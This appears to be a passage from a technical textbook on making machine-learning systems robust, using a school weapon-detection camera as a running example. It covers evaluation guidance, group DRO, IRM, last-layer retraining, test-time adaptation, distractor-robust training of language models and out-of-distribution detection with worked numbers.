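Japan's AI Safety Institute has turned much of this into questions for evaluators in its *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2024), which reached version 1.20 on 7 July 2026. The guide covers systems built on large language models, including those that take in images. It would therefore cover a vision-language model doing the same job as the school's specialised classifier, but not the classifier itself.

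For text, AISI Japan suggests that evaluators submit the same input several times and then several inputs with similar meanings, and check whether the outputs are consistent. They should also try typing errors, garbled characters, variant spellings and hostile prompts. For images, the list is closer to the school's problems:

- Does the system remain stable when an image has nothing to do with the question or instruction?
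- Does it still answer accurately when a moving object is blurred or another object partly hides it?
- Does it stick to the facts when the accompanying text is false, such as a question that attributes a picture of one country's customs to another country?
- Does it remain stable when it receives an optical illusion or a similarly confusing picture?
- Can it recognise an object without the things that usually appear beside it, such as a dummy without a baby?

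The last question tests for shortcuts, as swapping the object in an actor's hand would at the school.

The July revision was mainly about agents. The official slides, AISI Japan's *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2026), add a robustness check on whether an agent's output stays consistent when it exchanges information with other agents over several steps. A small inconsistency in one answer can carry over into the next, so testing each step separately may miss it.

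AISI Japan expects developers and providers to do most of the evaluation themselves and to repeat it during development, before release and while the system is in use. It also recommends bringing in experts who did not work on the system, from inside or outside the organisation. These experts are well placed to keep the locked test set.

Most of the robustness questions concern stability, but a stable system can still give wrong answers. Only a few questions, such as those on blurred objects and false text, require a correct answer. The checklist also gives no pass marks or sample sizes. An evaluator who ticks "remains stable with unrelated images" after trying 30 lunchboxes without a failure has shown, at 95% confidence, only that the program fails on fewer than about one in ten such images.

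## Training a model to perform steadily across conditions

When a system performs badly under some condition in testing, the developer can exclude that condition from the operating range or try to train a better model. For example, one version of the school's program detects 98% of weapons by day and 68% at night. Its developer could raise the night-time figure in several ways. Each needs different data, and most make something else worse.

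Ordinary training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, to make its average loss on the training data as small as possible. The loss measures how wrong a prediction is. Researchers call this procedure empirical risk minimisation (ERM). With θ for the weights and *n* training examples, the aim is to

minimise over θ: (loss on example 1 + loss on example 2 + … + loss on example *n*) / *n*

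Average error hides poor performance in some settings during training, just as it does in testing. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) compares two models in a small example. One is wrong 30% of the time in every setting. The other makes no errors in half the settings and is wrong 50% of the time in the rest. The second model's average error is 25%, so ERM selects it, even though its answers to yes-or-no questions are no better than chance in half the settings.

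### More varied data

The simplest remedy is to add training examples from the condition in which the model fails. For the school, that means footage of replica guns and harmless objects, filmed after dark on several evenings with different people.

To remove a shortcut, the developer needs examples in which relying on the cue gives the wrong answer. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 images of an object held stiffly at the hip, and 900 of the objects are weapons. Adding 800 images of phones, wallets and clarinets held the same way reduces the share of weapons to half. If weapons also make up half of the images with other postures, arm position no longer helps predict whether the object is a weapon.

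A less expensive method is augmentation, in which the developer makes altered copies of existing images, such as darker or mirrored ones, and keeps their labels. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes this as "feature removal", because a model that sees the same label on bright and dark copies learns to rely less on brightness. Augmentation helps if the developer happens to alter whatever differs between training and use. It does harm if the alteration removes something the model needs, as when heavy blur erases the barrel of the gun.

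Varied training data can also make a model less reliant on shortcuts the developer has not thought of. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models, from the Llama and Qwen families, on images with many kinds of misleading cue, then tested them on kinds not in the training set. The larger the share of misleading images in training, the better both models did on the unseen kinds. Their accuracy on ordinary images fell, possibly because shortcuts had been helping them there.

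### Putting the worst group first

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, changes what the training minimises. The developer divides the training data into *m* groups. If *L*₁(θ) is the average loss on group 1, and so on, the aim is to

minimise over θ: the maximum of *L*₁(θ), *L*₂(θ), …, *L*ₘ(θ)

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built a data set called Waterbirds for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water, and trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most of the waterbirds are over water and most of the landbirds are over land, so a network can classify most of the images by background alone. Bird type and background together define four groups. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

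Suppose one network has a loss of 2.0 on waterbirds on land and 0.1 on each of the other three groups, while another has a loss of 0.2 on all four. Waterbirds on land are only 1.2% of the data, so the first network's average loss is about 0.12, and ERM selects it over the second, whose average is 0.2. Group DRO selects the second, steadier network because its highest group loss is 0.2, compared with 2.0 for the first.

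The training program keeps a weight for each group and raises it whenever the group's loss is high. For example, two groups might start at 50% each and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2. With a step size of 1, the program multiplies their weights by e^0.2 and e^1.2 and rescales them to add up to 100%. The harder group then has 73% of the weight, so its examples have more influence on the next update. Sagawa and colleagues found that this added less than 5% to the training time.

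The method often fails on its own. A large network can memorise its training images, which brings the training loss close to zero in every group and leaves almost no worst-group loss to reduce. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which networks had to recognise blond hair, group DRO with standard settings scored 41.1% on the worst group of test images, the same as ERM. The researchers therefore had to prevent memorisation, by penalising large weights much more heavily than usual or by stopping the training early. Because small groups are easier to memorise, they also added a margin of *C*/√*n* to the loss of a group with *n* images, so a group of 100 images gets ten times the margin of a group of 10,000.

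With these changes, group DRO did far better on the worst group. The comparison also includes upweighting, a simpler method that samples every group equally often. In the third data set, MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the shortcut is to rely on words such as "never".

| Data set | Worst group: ERM | Worst group: upweighting | Worst group: group DRO | Average: ERM | Average: group DRO |
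|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, but not for the inputs the model receives once it is in use. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) found that group DRO reached 83% accuracy on the Waterbirds minority group with all the labels, but did no better than ERM's 60% when some were missing.

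The protection also covers only the groups the developer has defined. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the Waterbirds minority group, and the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods dropped noticeably. At the school, a program could do well on "night" in September, when pupils wear hoodies, and badly on "night" in January, when they wear thick coats.

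### Retraining only the last layer

Most image classifiers compute a list of features and combine them into class scores in a final layer. A network that misclassifies waterbirds pictured over land may still have learned what a waterbird looks like but give the background too much weight.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by replacing the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained on standard Waterbirds data classified 73.8% of the worst group correctly with the original backgrounds and 93.7% with grey ones. Even a network trained without any birds on the "wrong" background improved from 38.4% to 94%.

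Their remedy is to keep the features, throw away the last layer and train a new one on a small set of images in which all groups are equally common. Suppose the gap between the weapon and harmless scores in the school's program is

*d* = 1 × (barrel shape) + 3 × (arm at the hip) − 1

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. A crisp packet held at the hip gets a gap of 2, or 88% confidence in a weapon. A gun held at arm's length gets a gap of 0, or 50%. If retraining changes the weights from 1 and 3 to 4 and 0.2, the crisp packet drops to 31% and the gun rises to 95%. The program still detects the same features as before.

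On Waterbirds, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, about the same as with group DRO, but lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3%. The new layer takes minutes to train on a single graphics processor, and only the small balanced set needs group labels.

The method can't recover information that the network has discarded. Kirichenko and colleagues found that it performed poorly when a very simple cue predicted the answer perfectly in training and the real feature was much harder to learn. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard useful features before the last layer. They trained the new classifier on features from all layers instead, and worst-group accuracy improved on several standard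 tests.

Developers should also try the crudest option, deleting images until all groups are the same size, and use a more elaborate method only if it does better. On Waterbirds, this leaves about 224 of the 4,795 images, but models trained on them still reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% in the results that Kirichenko and colleagues collected.

### What the average loses

In all these Waterbirds results, average accuracy fell as worst-group accuracy rose. With group DRO, a network made about 35 more errors per 1,000 typical images and about 277 fewer per 1,000 images in the worst group.

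The loss is hard to avoid because a shortcut is informative as long as conditions stay the same. If most birds over water are waterbirds, the background helps a model identify the bird in a blurred photograph. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) shows mathematically that relying on such a cue can lower the error on data like the training data, and that the benefit disappears when the cue and the real feature vary independently.

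Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common the weak slice is and how much errors on it matter. Suppose the developer retrains the school's program and it now detects 94% of weapons by day and 90% at night.

| | Day | Night | Average, 10% of cases at night | Average, 40% of cases at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 98% | 68% | 95% | 86% |
| After retraining | 94% | 90% | 93.6% | 92.4% |

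The two versions have the same average when about 15% of cases occur at night. Above that share, the retrained program has the higher average. Below it, the retrained program has the lower average because it detects slightly less during the day, but it still misses far fewer cases at night. Neither version meets the school's minimum of 95% in each slice, so the developer would still need better night-time footage or better cameras.

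The developer also has to check false alerts again. Giving more weight to weapons at night can make the program more likely to report a weapon in any dark image, and with 200,000 harmless objects a day, even a tiny increase in the false alert rate matters. Four groups, divided by light (day or night) and by correct answer (weapon or harmless object), are therefore better than two groups divided only by light.

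### Looking for relations that hold everywhere

Group DRO requires the developer to know which cue is misleading, whereas invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is designed to identify it from the data. IRM needs training data from several environments, such as different schools, and favours features whose relation to the right answer is the same in all of them.

Suppose that among images of an object held at the hip, 90% show a weapon in footage from school A and 80% in footage from school B. The odds of a weapon are then 9 to 1 at A and 4 to 1 at B, so for this cue the best last layer for A would add ln 9, or about 2.2, to the weapon score, and the best one for B would add ln 4, or about 1.4. No last layer that uses the cue is best for both schools. A last layer that uses only the shape of a barrel can be best for both if that shape is equally informative at each. IRM adds a penalty, weighted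 by a number λ, to the ordinary loss. The penalty grows as the shared last layer gets further from the best one for each environment.

The penalty can't detect a cue that is equally strong in every training environment. For example, if everybody holds guns at the hip in all thirty schools, training on thirty schools is no better for this purpose than training on one.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compares the performance of text classifiers under three test conditions. The classifiers were trained on data in which a cue about an actor correlated with the label, then tested with the cue absent, pointing to the right label, or pointing to the wrong one.

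| Test condition | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Cue points to the right label | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Cue points to the wrong label | 57.4% | 67.1% |
| Best minus worst | 29.6 points | 5.5 points |

With the three conditions weighted equally, average accuracy is 73.4% for ERM and 70.4% for IRM. A developer who looked only at the average would reject IRM, although its accuracy varies less than a fifth as much across conditions. IRM is four points less accurate on ordinary text, so the better choice depends on how often the cue will be wrong in use.

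### Does ordinary training do just as well?

Many researchers doubt that special methods are worth the trouble, largely because of a 2020 paper by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a common test of methods for handling a new domain, such as sketches when the training data contain only photographs, paintings and cartoons. They trained 45,900 networks with nine methods on seven data sets, each time holding out one domain for testing. They also gave ERM the advantages that new methods usually get, including a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning.

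Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) had an average accuracy of 67.0%. The best special method, CORAL, which makes the features from different domains statistically similar, averaged 67.2%. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) averaged 66.0% and group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) 65.5%. ERM also beat the best published results on the four data sets where the researchers compared them.

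The result depended partly on how the researchers chose each method's settings. On Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour is misleading in the test, IRM and ERM both scored about 52% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings using data from the training domains. When they used data from the test domain instead, IRM reached 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. IRM can evidently solve this problem, but a developer without data from the new domain wouldn't know which settings to use.

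The next year, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, gave another reason to concentrate on ordinary accuracy. They evaluated more than 3,000 models on familiar data and on data from a different source. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, on scales that spread out values near 0 and 100%, the models lay close to a straight line. For 219 models trained on ImageNet and tested on a newly collected version, the fit had an *R*² of 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Larger training sets, longer training and different settings moved models along the same line.

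The models were less accurate on the new ImageNet photographs than on the old ones, so their performance wasn't steady, but those that did best on the old photographs also did best on the new ones. With a linear relationship of this kind, a model that improves from 90% to 95% on familiar data might improve from 78% to 87% on new data.

The pattern has exceptions. In one, which resembles the pneumonia case, models that were 95% accurate on slides of breast tissue from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on slides from a hospital outside the training data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the pattern, so that the models that do best on familiar data do worst on new data.

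More recent evidence still favours ordinary training on DomainBed. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) calls the strength of ordinary training a "persistent puzzle" and cites a 2025 study in which ERM++, a more carefully tuned version of it, reportedly beat all recent special methods. It also cites a 2021 theoretical result that IRM and its relatives do not fundamentally improve on ERM. Outside DomainBed, the 2020 comparison of natural shifts and the LAION-C results are also consistent with the case for scale and varied data.

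Group DRO gains 28 points on Waterbirds but does worse than ERM on DomainBed. It is designed for new mixtures of known groups, which suits Waterbirds, where all four test groups also appear in the training data and the developer knows which group each image belongs to. In DomainBed, the test domain isn't in the training data, and good performance on the worst of photographs, paintings and cartoons doesn't guarantee good performance on sketches.

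Studies also use different measures. DomainBed averages accuracy over domains, and the actor test shows how an average can favour ERM while hiding large swings in performance. Baseline scores vary too. ERM scored 63.7% on the worst Waterbirds group in one study and 74.9% in another, so a new method can look 11 points better simply because its inventors tuned ERM less carefully.

When the shift in conditions is unknown, no special training method has shown a dependable advantage over well-tuned ordinary training. Several teams have found large gains from special methods when the groups are known and have labelled examples.

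### Fine-tuning a large pretrained model

Developers who want the benefits of scale rarely train a model from scratch. It is easier to take a model that a company has already trained on a large and varied dataset and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on examples of the task.

Fine-tuning can undo some of the advantage. If the school's 5,000 images all come from one summer, training on them may alter features that would have helped the model in snow. The developer can limit the damage by training the last layer first, then adjusting the other layers in small steps, and stopping as soon as accuracy on a held-out condition starts to fall.

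Another option is to average the weights of the model before and after fine-tuning:

new weight = (1 − α) × pretrained weight + α × fine-tuned weight

If fine-tuning changed a weight from 0.40 to 0.60, then α = 0.25 gives 0.45. The developer does this for every weight and gets a single model that runs as fast as either of the two models. This generally works only if one model's training started from the other, because two separately trained networks may store the same feature in different places. The developer can compare eleven values of α from 0 to 1 on summer images and on a validation set of winter images, but should not use the final test images to choose α.

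Pretraining doesn't help equally with every shift. Miller and colleagues found that on wildlife camera photographs, pretrained models followed a different line from models trained from scratch, but on satellite images both followed the same line. With the tissue slides, pretraining didn't make accuracy at the new hospital more predictable. Strong augmentation reduced the variation but didn't eliminate it.

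### Adapting a model during use

Test-time adaptation keeps updating a model after deployment, using unlabelled inputs. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz considered it promising because it lets a model respond to shifts in the data that its developer didn't foresee.

One technique corrects the scale of the numbers inside the network. If images at dusk make a feature's values much lower than they were in training, the software uses the mean and spread of that feature's values in recent images to bring them back to the usual range. This takes little computation, but it relies on the recent images being a fair sample. After an hour of empty corridors, the first group of pupils to walk past may produce very unusual values.

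A riskier technique adjusts the weights to make the model's answers more confident. It reduces the entropy of the answer, which for probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₖ is

*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ)

An answer split 60% to 40% has an entropy of 0.67, and one split 95% to 5% has an entropy of 0.20. If the program is 60% confident that an umbrella is a weapon, lowering the entropy can push its confidence to 95%, because the formula doesn't use the right answer.

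Adaptation is especially unsuitable for the school because nearly all of the 200,000 objects a day are harmless, so the program could reach very low entropy by labelling everything harmless with high confidence. False alerts would fall to zero, and staff would probably think the program had improved. A developer who uses adaptation should let it change only a few weights, keep the original model, and regularly run both versions on labelled images that include replica guns, since the acceptance test results apply only to the version that was tested.

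Giving the model information about its surroundings is often safer than letting its weights drift. The theory in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* favours this approach when the relation between input and answer differs between domains. The school's program could take the camera's location and the drama club's timetable as inputs, so that a sword shape on the stage during rehearsal would count for less than the same shape at the front gate.

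### Training language models to ignore irrelevant text

Irrelevant text can mislead a language model, much as the background behind the bird can mislead an image classifier. Lee and colleagues, who built NoisyBench, also made a training set called NoisyInstruct. It pairs questions with a hint, a distractor, both or neither, so that a model can't succeed by always using the extra text or always ignoring it.

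The researchers compared three ways of training on this data. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, it writes its own answers and gets a reward when the final answer is right. Their own method adds a "rationale-aware reward". The model has to copy or paraphrase the useful material into a marked part of its reasoning, and another model checks that part against a reference. The added reward can tell a lucky guess from an answer that came from the right document, which an outcome reward alone can't do.

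The scores below are harmonic means over NoisyBench's eleven tests with hard negatives, the distractors that resemble the question.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 6.3 | 41.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| Outcome reward | 31.5 | 23.4 | 42.3 |
| Outcome and rationale-aware rewards | 33.4 | 25.6 | 44.4 |

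Supervised fine-tuning made both Qwen models worse, which Lee and colleagues attribute to forgetting of earlier skills. They also count the outcome reward among the methods that "fail to ensure robustness". That judgement is harsh for Qwen3-4B, since the outcome reward accounted for 6.9 of the 8.8 points gained. For the largest model, the outcome reward added only 0.7 points, and most of the small gain came from the additional reward.

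Some of the improvement may come from better reasoning rather than robustness. With both rewards, Qwen3-4B's scores rose from 14.4 to 25.5 on competition mathematics and from 20.8 to 36.8 on graduate-level science, but only from 29.0 to 32.0 on one test of finding answers across several documents. A model that had only become better at reasoning would show much the same pattern. To separate the two effects, a developer should compare the trained and untrained models on the same questions without distractors.

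One figure in the study's results is probably wrong. For Qwen3-4B with random documents, the results table gives the combined rewards a harmonic mean of 55.5, up from 35.7 without training. But the eleven scores in that row have a harmonic mean of about 44.6, and their arithmetic mean, which a harmonic mean can't exceed, is 51.0. If the individual scores are right, the gain is about 25%, not 55%. Anyone quoting the figure should check the current version, which the ICLR conference lists under the new subtitle *How Test-Time Reasoning Fails with Contextual Distractors*.

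Fine-tuning did help in *GSM-Noise* (2026), which trained models to rewrite a noisy problem in a cleaner form before solving it. Performance improved by 4–13% with supervised fine-tuning and 3–25% with reinforcement learning. Instructing the models to clean up the input first, without training them to do so, improved it by 2–12%. The tasks are narrower than NoisyBench's, but the contrast suggests that examples showing how to remove the noise may help where examples of final answers do not.

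Google DeepMind's consistency training, from 2025, trains a model to give the same answer when a prompt contains added text that should make no difference. The developer uses the model's own answer to the clean prompt as the target, so nobody has to supply the right answers. Another version trains the model's internal activations to match instead of its words. The researchers aimed the method at flattery, where the added text is a user's mistaken opinion, and at jailbreaks, where it is a wrapper around a harmful request. Using it against ordinary irrelevant text is a natural extension, but success with one kind of added text doesn't guarantee success with another.

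For the language model that screens the school's alerts, the developer could pair each image description with a copy that also contains the lunch menu. This method trains only for consistency, so if the model wrongly dismisses an alert without the menu, it will learn to dismiss it with the menu too. The developer should therefore leave out pairs where the answer to the original description is known to be wrong. The developer should also include some pairs where the added text is relevant and should change the answer, or the model may learn to ignore a note that a pupil has brought a replica gun for the school play.

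### Which method to try first

When developers know which group a model performs poorly on, a good first step is to retrain the last layer on a small labelled set with equal numbers from each group. This takes little computing and quickly shows whether the network has already learned the features it needs. If it hasn't, the next step is to add more varied examples of the weak group and train the whole network, using group DRO if every training example has a group label. It helps to compare each result with that of simply deleting images until the groups are the same size.

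When the shift is unknown, the first things to use are a strong pretrained model, the most varied data available and careful fine-tuning. Settings are best chosen by testing on one entire school or season kept out of training, because a random sample of the training data won't show how the model handles a new place or season. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is worth trying when the data come from several environments and a suspected shortcut is stronger in some than in others. Adapting the model during use is the last option to try, and only with regular checks against labelled data.

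The best first step is to keep irrelevant text out of the prompt. If that isn't possible, the next step is to ask the model to extract the relevant facts before it answers, which requires no training. A developer who can train the model should then try consistency training on irrelevant text that the system actually receives, or reinforcement learning if there is a reliable way to check the answers. Before replacing the untrained model, the developer should compare its individual answers with those of the trained model.

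## Recognising inputs the system should not judge

No training set covers everything a camera will record, so the program also needs a way to decline an input and pass it to a person, which is called abstention. The hard part is choosing which inputs to decline. The best-studied approach is out-of-distribution detection, which tries to identify inputs of a kind not found in the training data.

Most detectors score how familiar each input is and decline those that score below a threshold. An unfamiliar input can still be related to the program's task. Static from a broken camera is both unfamiliar and unrelated, so the program should decline it. The school entrance in the first snowfall is unfamiliar but related, and the school would prefer a program that can handle it. If the training data contained many lunchboxes, a lunchbox is familiar, so the detector will let the program judge it, rightly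 or wrongly.

### Softmax confidence and the energy score

The simplest familiarity score is the maximum softmax probability, the classifier's confidence in its top class. It requires no extra computation, because the classifier already produces it. But softmax depends only on the gaps between class scores. The handgun, with scores of 6, 1 and 0, and the lunchbox, with scores of −4, −9 and −10, therefore both get 99.1%, and no threshold can separate them.

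Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the general level of the class scores. It uses their log-sum-exp:

*L* = ln(e^(*s*₁) + e^(*s*₂) + … + e^(*s*ₖ))

The energy is −*L*, so a familiar input should have a low energy and a high *L*. For the handgun, the exponentials add up to about 407.1, so *L* is 6.0. For the lunchbox, every exponential is smaller by a factor of e¹⁰, so *L* is 10 lower, at −4.0. With a threshold of zero, the program would judge the handgun and decline to judge the lunchbox.

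The two scores are closely related:

ln(maximum softmax probability) = highest class score − *L*

For both objects, the right-hand side is about −0.009, which gives 99.1%. Liu and colleagues point out that the highest score and *L* both tend to be larger for familiar inputs, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the useful information. In one of their examples, a network trained on photographs of animals and vehicles was almost equally confident about a familiar picture (1.0) and a picture of a house number (0.99), but *L* was 11.19 for the familiar picture and 7.11 for the house number.

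The energy score has a weakness because it depends on the general level of the class scores, which ordinary training doesn't determine. Liu and colleagues argue that training still tends to raise this level for familiar inputs, but whether it does depends on the network.

### Distance from the training data

Other detectors use the features that the last layer combines into class scores. The developer runs the training images through the network and records where the features of each class lie. A new image whose features are far from every class is probably unfamiliar.

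Plain distance is misleading because some features vary much more than others. The Mahalanobis distance therefore measures each difference against the usual spread. For two unrelated features with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, an image that differs from the class average by *d*₁ and *d*₂ has

squared distance = (*d*₁/σ₁)² + (*d*₂/σ₂)²

If two features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, a difference of 2 in the first adds 1 to the squared distance, while the same difference in the second adds 16. The full formula also accounts for features that rise and fall together. The detector uses the distance to the nearest class. The nearest-neighbour method is simpler and measures the distance to the closest individual training images, but the developer has to store the features of the training images.

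The Mahalanobis distance works very well with some networks and badly with others. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, traced much of this to the overall magnitude of the feature values, which varied far more than the method assumes. In the problem networks, the detector treated images with small feature values as familiar, whatever they showed. Plain black or single-coloured pictures often produce small values, so the detector accepted them.

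Their remedy is to divide each feature list by its length before measuring distances, so that (3, 4), which has a length of 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). They tested three networks on 17 simple kinds of artificial image and counted a test as failed if the method accepted at least 10% of the images. The original method failed 5, 10 and 14 of the tests on the three networks, and the new one failed none. A school whose cameras sometimes break should run tests like these before looking at any benchmark score.

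### Training on sample outliers

The developer can also show the network examples of what to decline. In outlier exposure, the training data include pictures from outside the task, and the loss rewards the network for spreading its confidence evenly over the classes when it sees one. With three classes, the loss on such a picture is

−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + ln *p*₃) / 3

This is about 3.68 for the lunchbox, which the network classifies as "weapon" with 99.1% confidence. The lowest possible value is 1.10, which the network reaches by giving each class a probability of one third.

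Liu and colleagues trained the energy instead, using a loss that penalises familiar images whose energy is above one limit and outliers whose energy is below another. They used a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. Without extra training, the network accepted an average of 51.0% of unfamiliar images when it used softmax confidence and 33.0% when it used energy. Training with a huge collection of web images as outliers reduced the average to 8.5% with outlier exposure and 3.3% with energy training.

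These results depend on how closely the outliers used in training resemble those the system encounters in use. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that energy training is, in the ideal case, equivalent to training a classifier to separate the familiar data from the chosen outliers. Such a classifier will not necessarily recognise other kinds of unfamiliar input.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with an extra class for "anything else" that contained cups and skyscrapers. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class, but it often misplaced hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines or keyboards than like cups. A developer who adds such a class to the school's program therefore needs examples of the objects pupils carry.

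Outlier exposure can also make a network worse at its main task. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, it lowered accuracy by over 10% on altered images that the network should still have recognised. Training the school's program to give low confidence scores to strange pictures may also lower its scores for pictures of guns in the snow.

### How well the detectors work

Researchers usually report two measures. The AUC here is the chance that a random familiar input gets a higher familiarity score than a random unfamiliar one. The false positive rate at 95% acceptance is the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. A lower rate is better, because "positive" means "accepted as familiar".

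The measures can rank methods differently. On pictures of house numbers, the energy score of Liu and colleagues let through fewer images than softmax (35.6% against 48.5%), but its AUC was slightly lower (91.0% against 91.9%). AUC averages performance over all thresholds, whereas a school will use only one.

*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (Lee and Kang, October 2026), the most recent broad comparison, tested detectors on 11 public networks trained on ImageNet. Müller and Hein had earlier tested 44 such networks. Both teams used the same five collections of unfamiliar images. The table shows averages in per cent.

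| Familiarity score | Unfamiliar images accepted, Müller and Hein | Unfamiliar images accepted, Lee and Kang | AUC, Lee and Kang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 52.7 | 61.5 | 82.0 |
| Energy | 53.0 | 63.4 | 75.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 48.9 | 57.4 | 84.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5 | – | – |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9 | 46.2 | 87.3 |
| VarRatio | – | 41.8 | 89.1 |

Lee and Kang's method, VarRatio, compares an image's distance to the nearest class with how much its distances to all the classes vary, since a familiar image should be close to one class and far from most others. Each team found that its own method did best, so these results call for some caution. But Lee and Kang, who did not develop Mahalanobis++, also found that it did much better than softmax and energy.

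The energy score did slightly worse than plain softmax confidence in both comparisons, despite its large advantage in 2020. In Lee and Kang's test, its AUC ranged from 52.5% (close to guessing) to 90.4%, depending on the network. A developer can't assume that a method that worked on one network will work on another.

Even VarRatio accepted about four in ten unfamiliar images, including 29.5% of those that differed greatly from the training data and 60.4% of those that resembled it. The choice of network matters as much as the choice of method. Müller and Hein got the rate down to 17.7% with the best of their 44 networks.

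The classifier itself may not need special training. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) compared four training losses on one small type of network, and the ordinary loss gave the most consistent detection.

Published scores can be far too high when a detector has learned from examples of unfamiliar inputs. Lee and Kang fitted a simple detector to the network's features, using familiar images and images from one unfamiliar collection. It wrongly accepted only 5.0% of other images from that collection. When they fitted it to the other collections and tested it on one it had never seen, it wrongly accepted 35.3%. The detector had largely learned to recognise particular collections. The common practice of tuning a single number on one collection did not cause this problem. For the school, a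 fair test would exclude a whole kind of object from the fitting, such as every musical instrument, rather than a random sample of pictures.

Benchmark errors can also make detectors look weaker than they are. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose "unfamiliar" images included a class from the training data. A detector scored an AUC of 32.6% on it, worse than guessing, and 91.1% after the mistake was corrected.

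Detectors can miss oddities that a person would notice at once. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026), the nearest-neighbour method had an AUC of 83.7% when stray ink on an image resembled the part the classifier relied on, but 62.1% when the ink looked different. If this carries over to the school, the detector may flag an odd black metal object more reliably than a bright yellow one, although the yellow one looks less like a gun.

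### Setting the threshold

To set the threshold, the developer collects familiarity scores for familiar images that were not in the training data and chooses the value that accepts the desired share of them. This requires no unfamiliar images. Researchers usually accept 95%, but as a convention for comparing methods, not a recommendation.

At the school, a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs sends 5% of the 200,000 daily judgements, or 10,000, to people. Reviewing them at five seconds each takes almost 14 hours a day. If 100 of the day's objects are unfamiliar and the detector catches 58 of them, only about one referral in 170 concerns an unfamiliar object.

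A looser threshold reduces the work but lets more unfamiliar inputs through. Suppose the scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and means 2 apart. The AUC is then about 92%, higher than any average in the table above.

| Familiar inputs accepted | Familiar inputs referred per day | Unfamiliar inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10,000 | 36% |
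| 99% | 2,000 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 200 | 86% |
| 99.99% | 20 | 96% |

If staff can look at only 20 referrals a day, this detector is almost useless as a check on every object.

A check for unfamiliar inputs could still be useful if it were applied only to alerts. With the version of the program that raises 200 false alerts a day, it would have to examine about 200 inputs a day instead of 200,000. If the program classified an unfamiliar object as a weapon, the guard would see the label "unfamiliar object" instead of "weapon, 99%". A person must still look at the object, because a real weapon can also be of an unfamiliar kind. The check would not catch an unfamiliar weapon that the program classified as harmless.

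Costs give a more principled threshold. It is worth referring an input when

chance of a wrong judgement × cost of that error > cost of a referral

Suppose the school considers a missed weapon a million times as bad as having to glance at a screen. It should then refer any object with more than a one-in-a-million chance of being a missed weapon. With one real weapon a year among 73 million judgements, the average object has a one-in-73-million chance, so a glance is worthwhile only if the image raises the odds more than about 73-fold. This calculation needs a reliable probability of error, which a familiarity score doesn't provide.

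A selective predictor is a system that answers only when it is likely to be right. Researchers plot the share of inputs it answers against its error rate on them. Suppose a classifier is right on 90 of 100 inputs, but on only 6 of the 10 it is least confident about. If it passes those 10 to people, it is right on 84 of the remaining 90, or 93.3%. Softmax confidence can be a good guide to which inputs to pass on, because many of the errors involve familiar but ambiguous objects.

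### Conformal prediction

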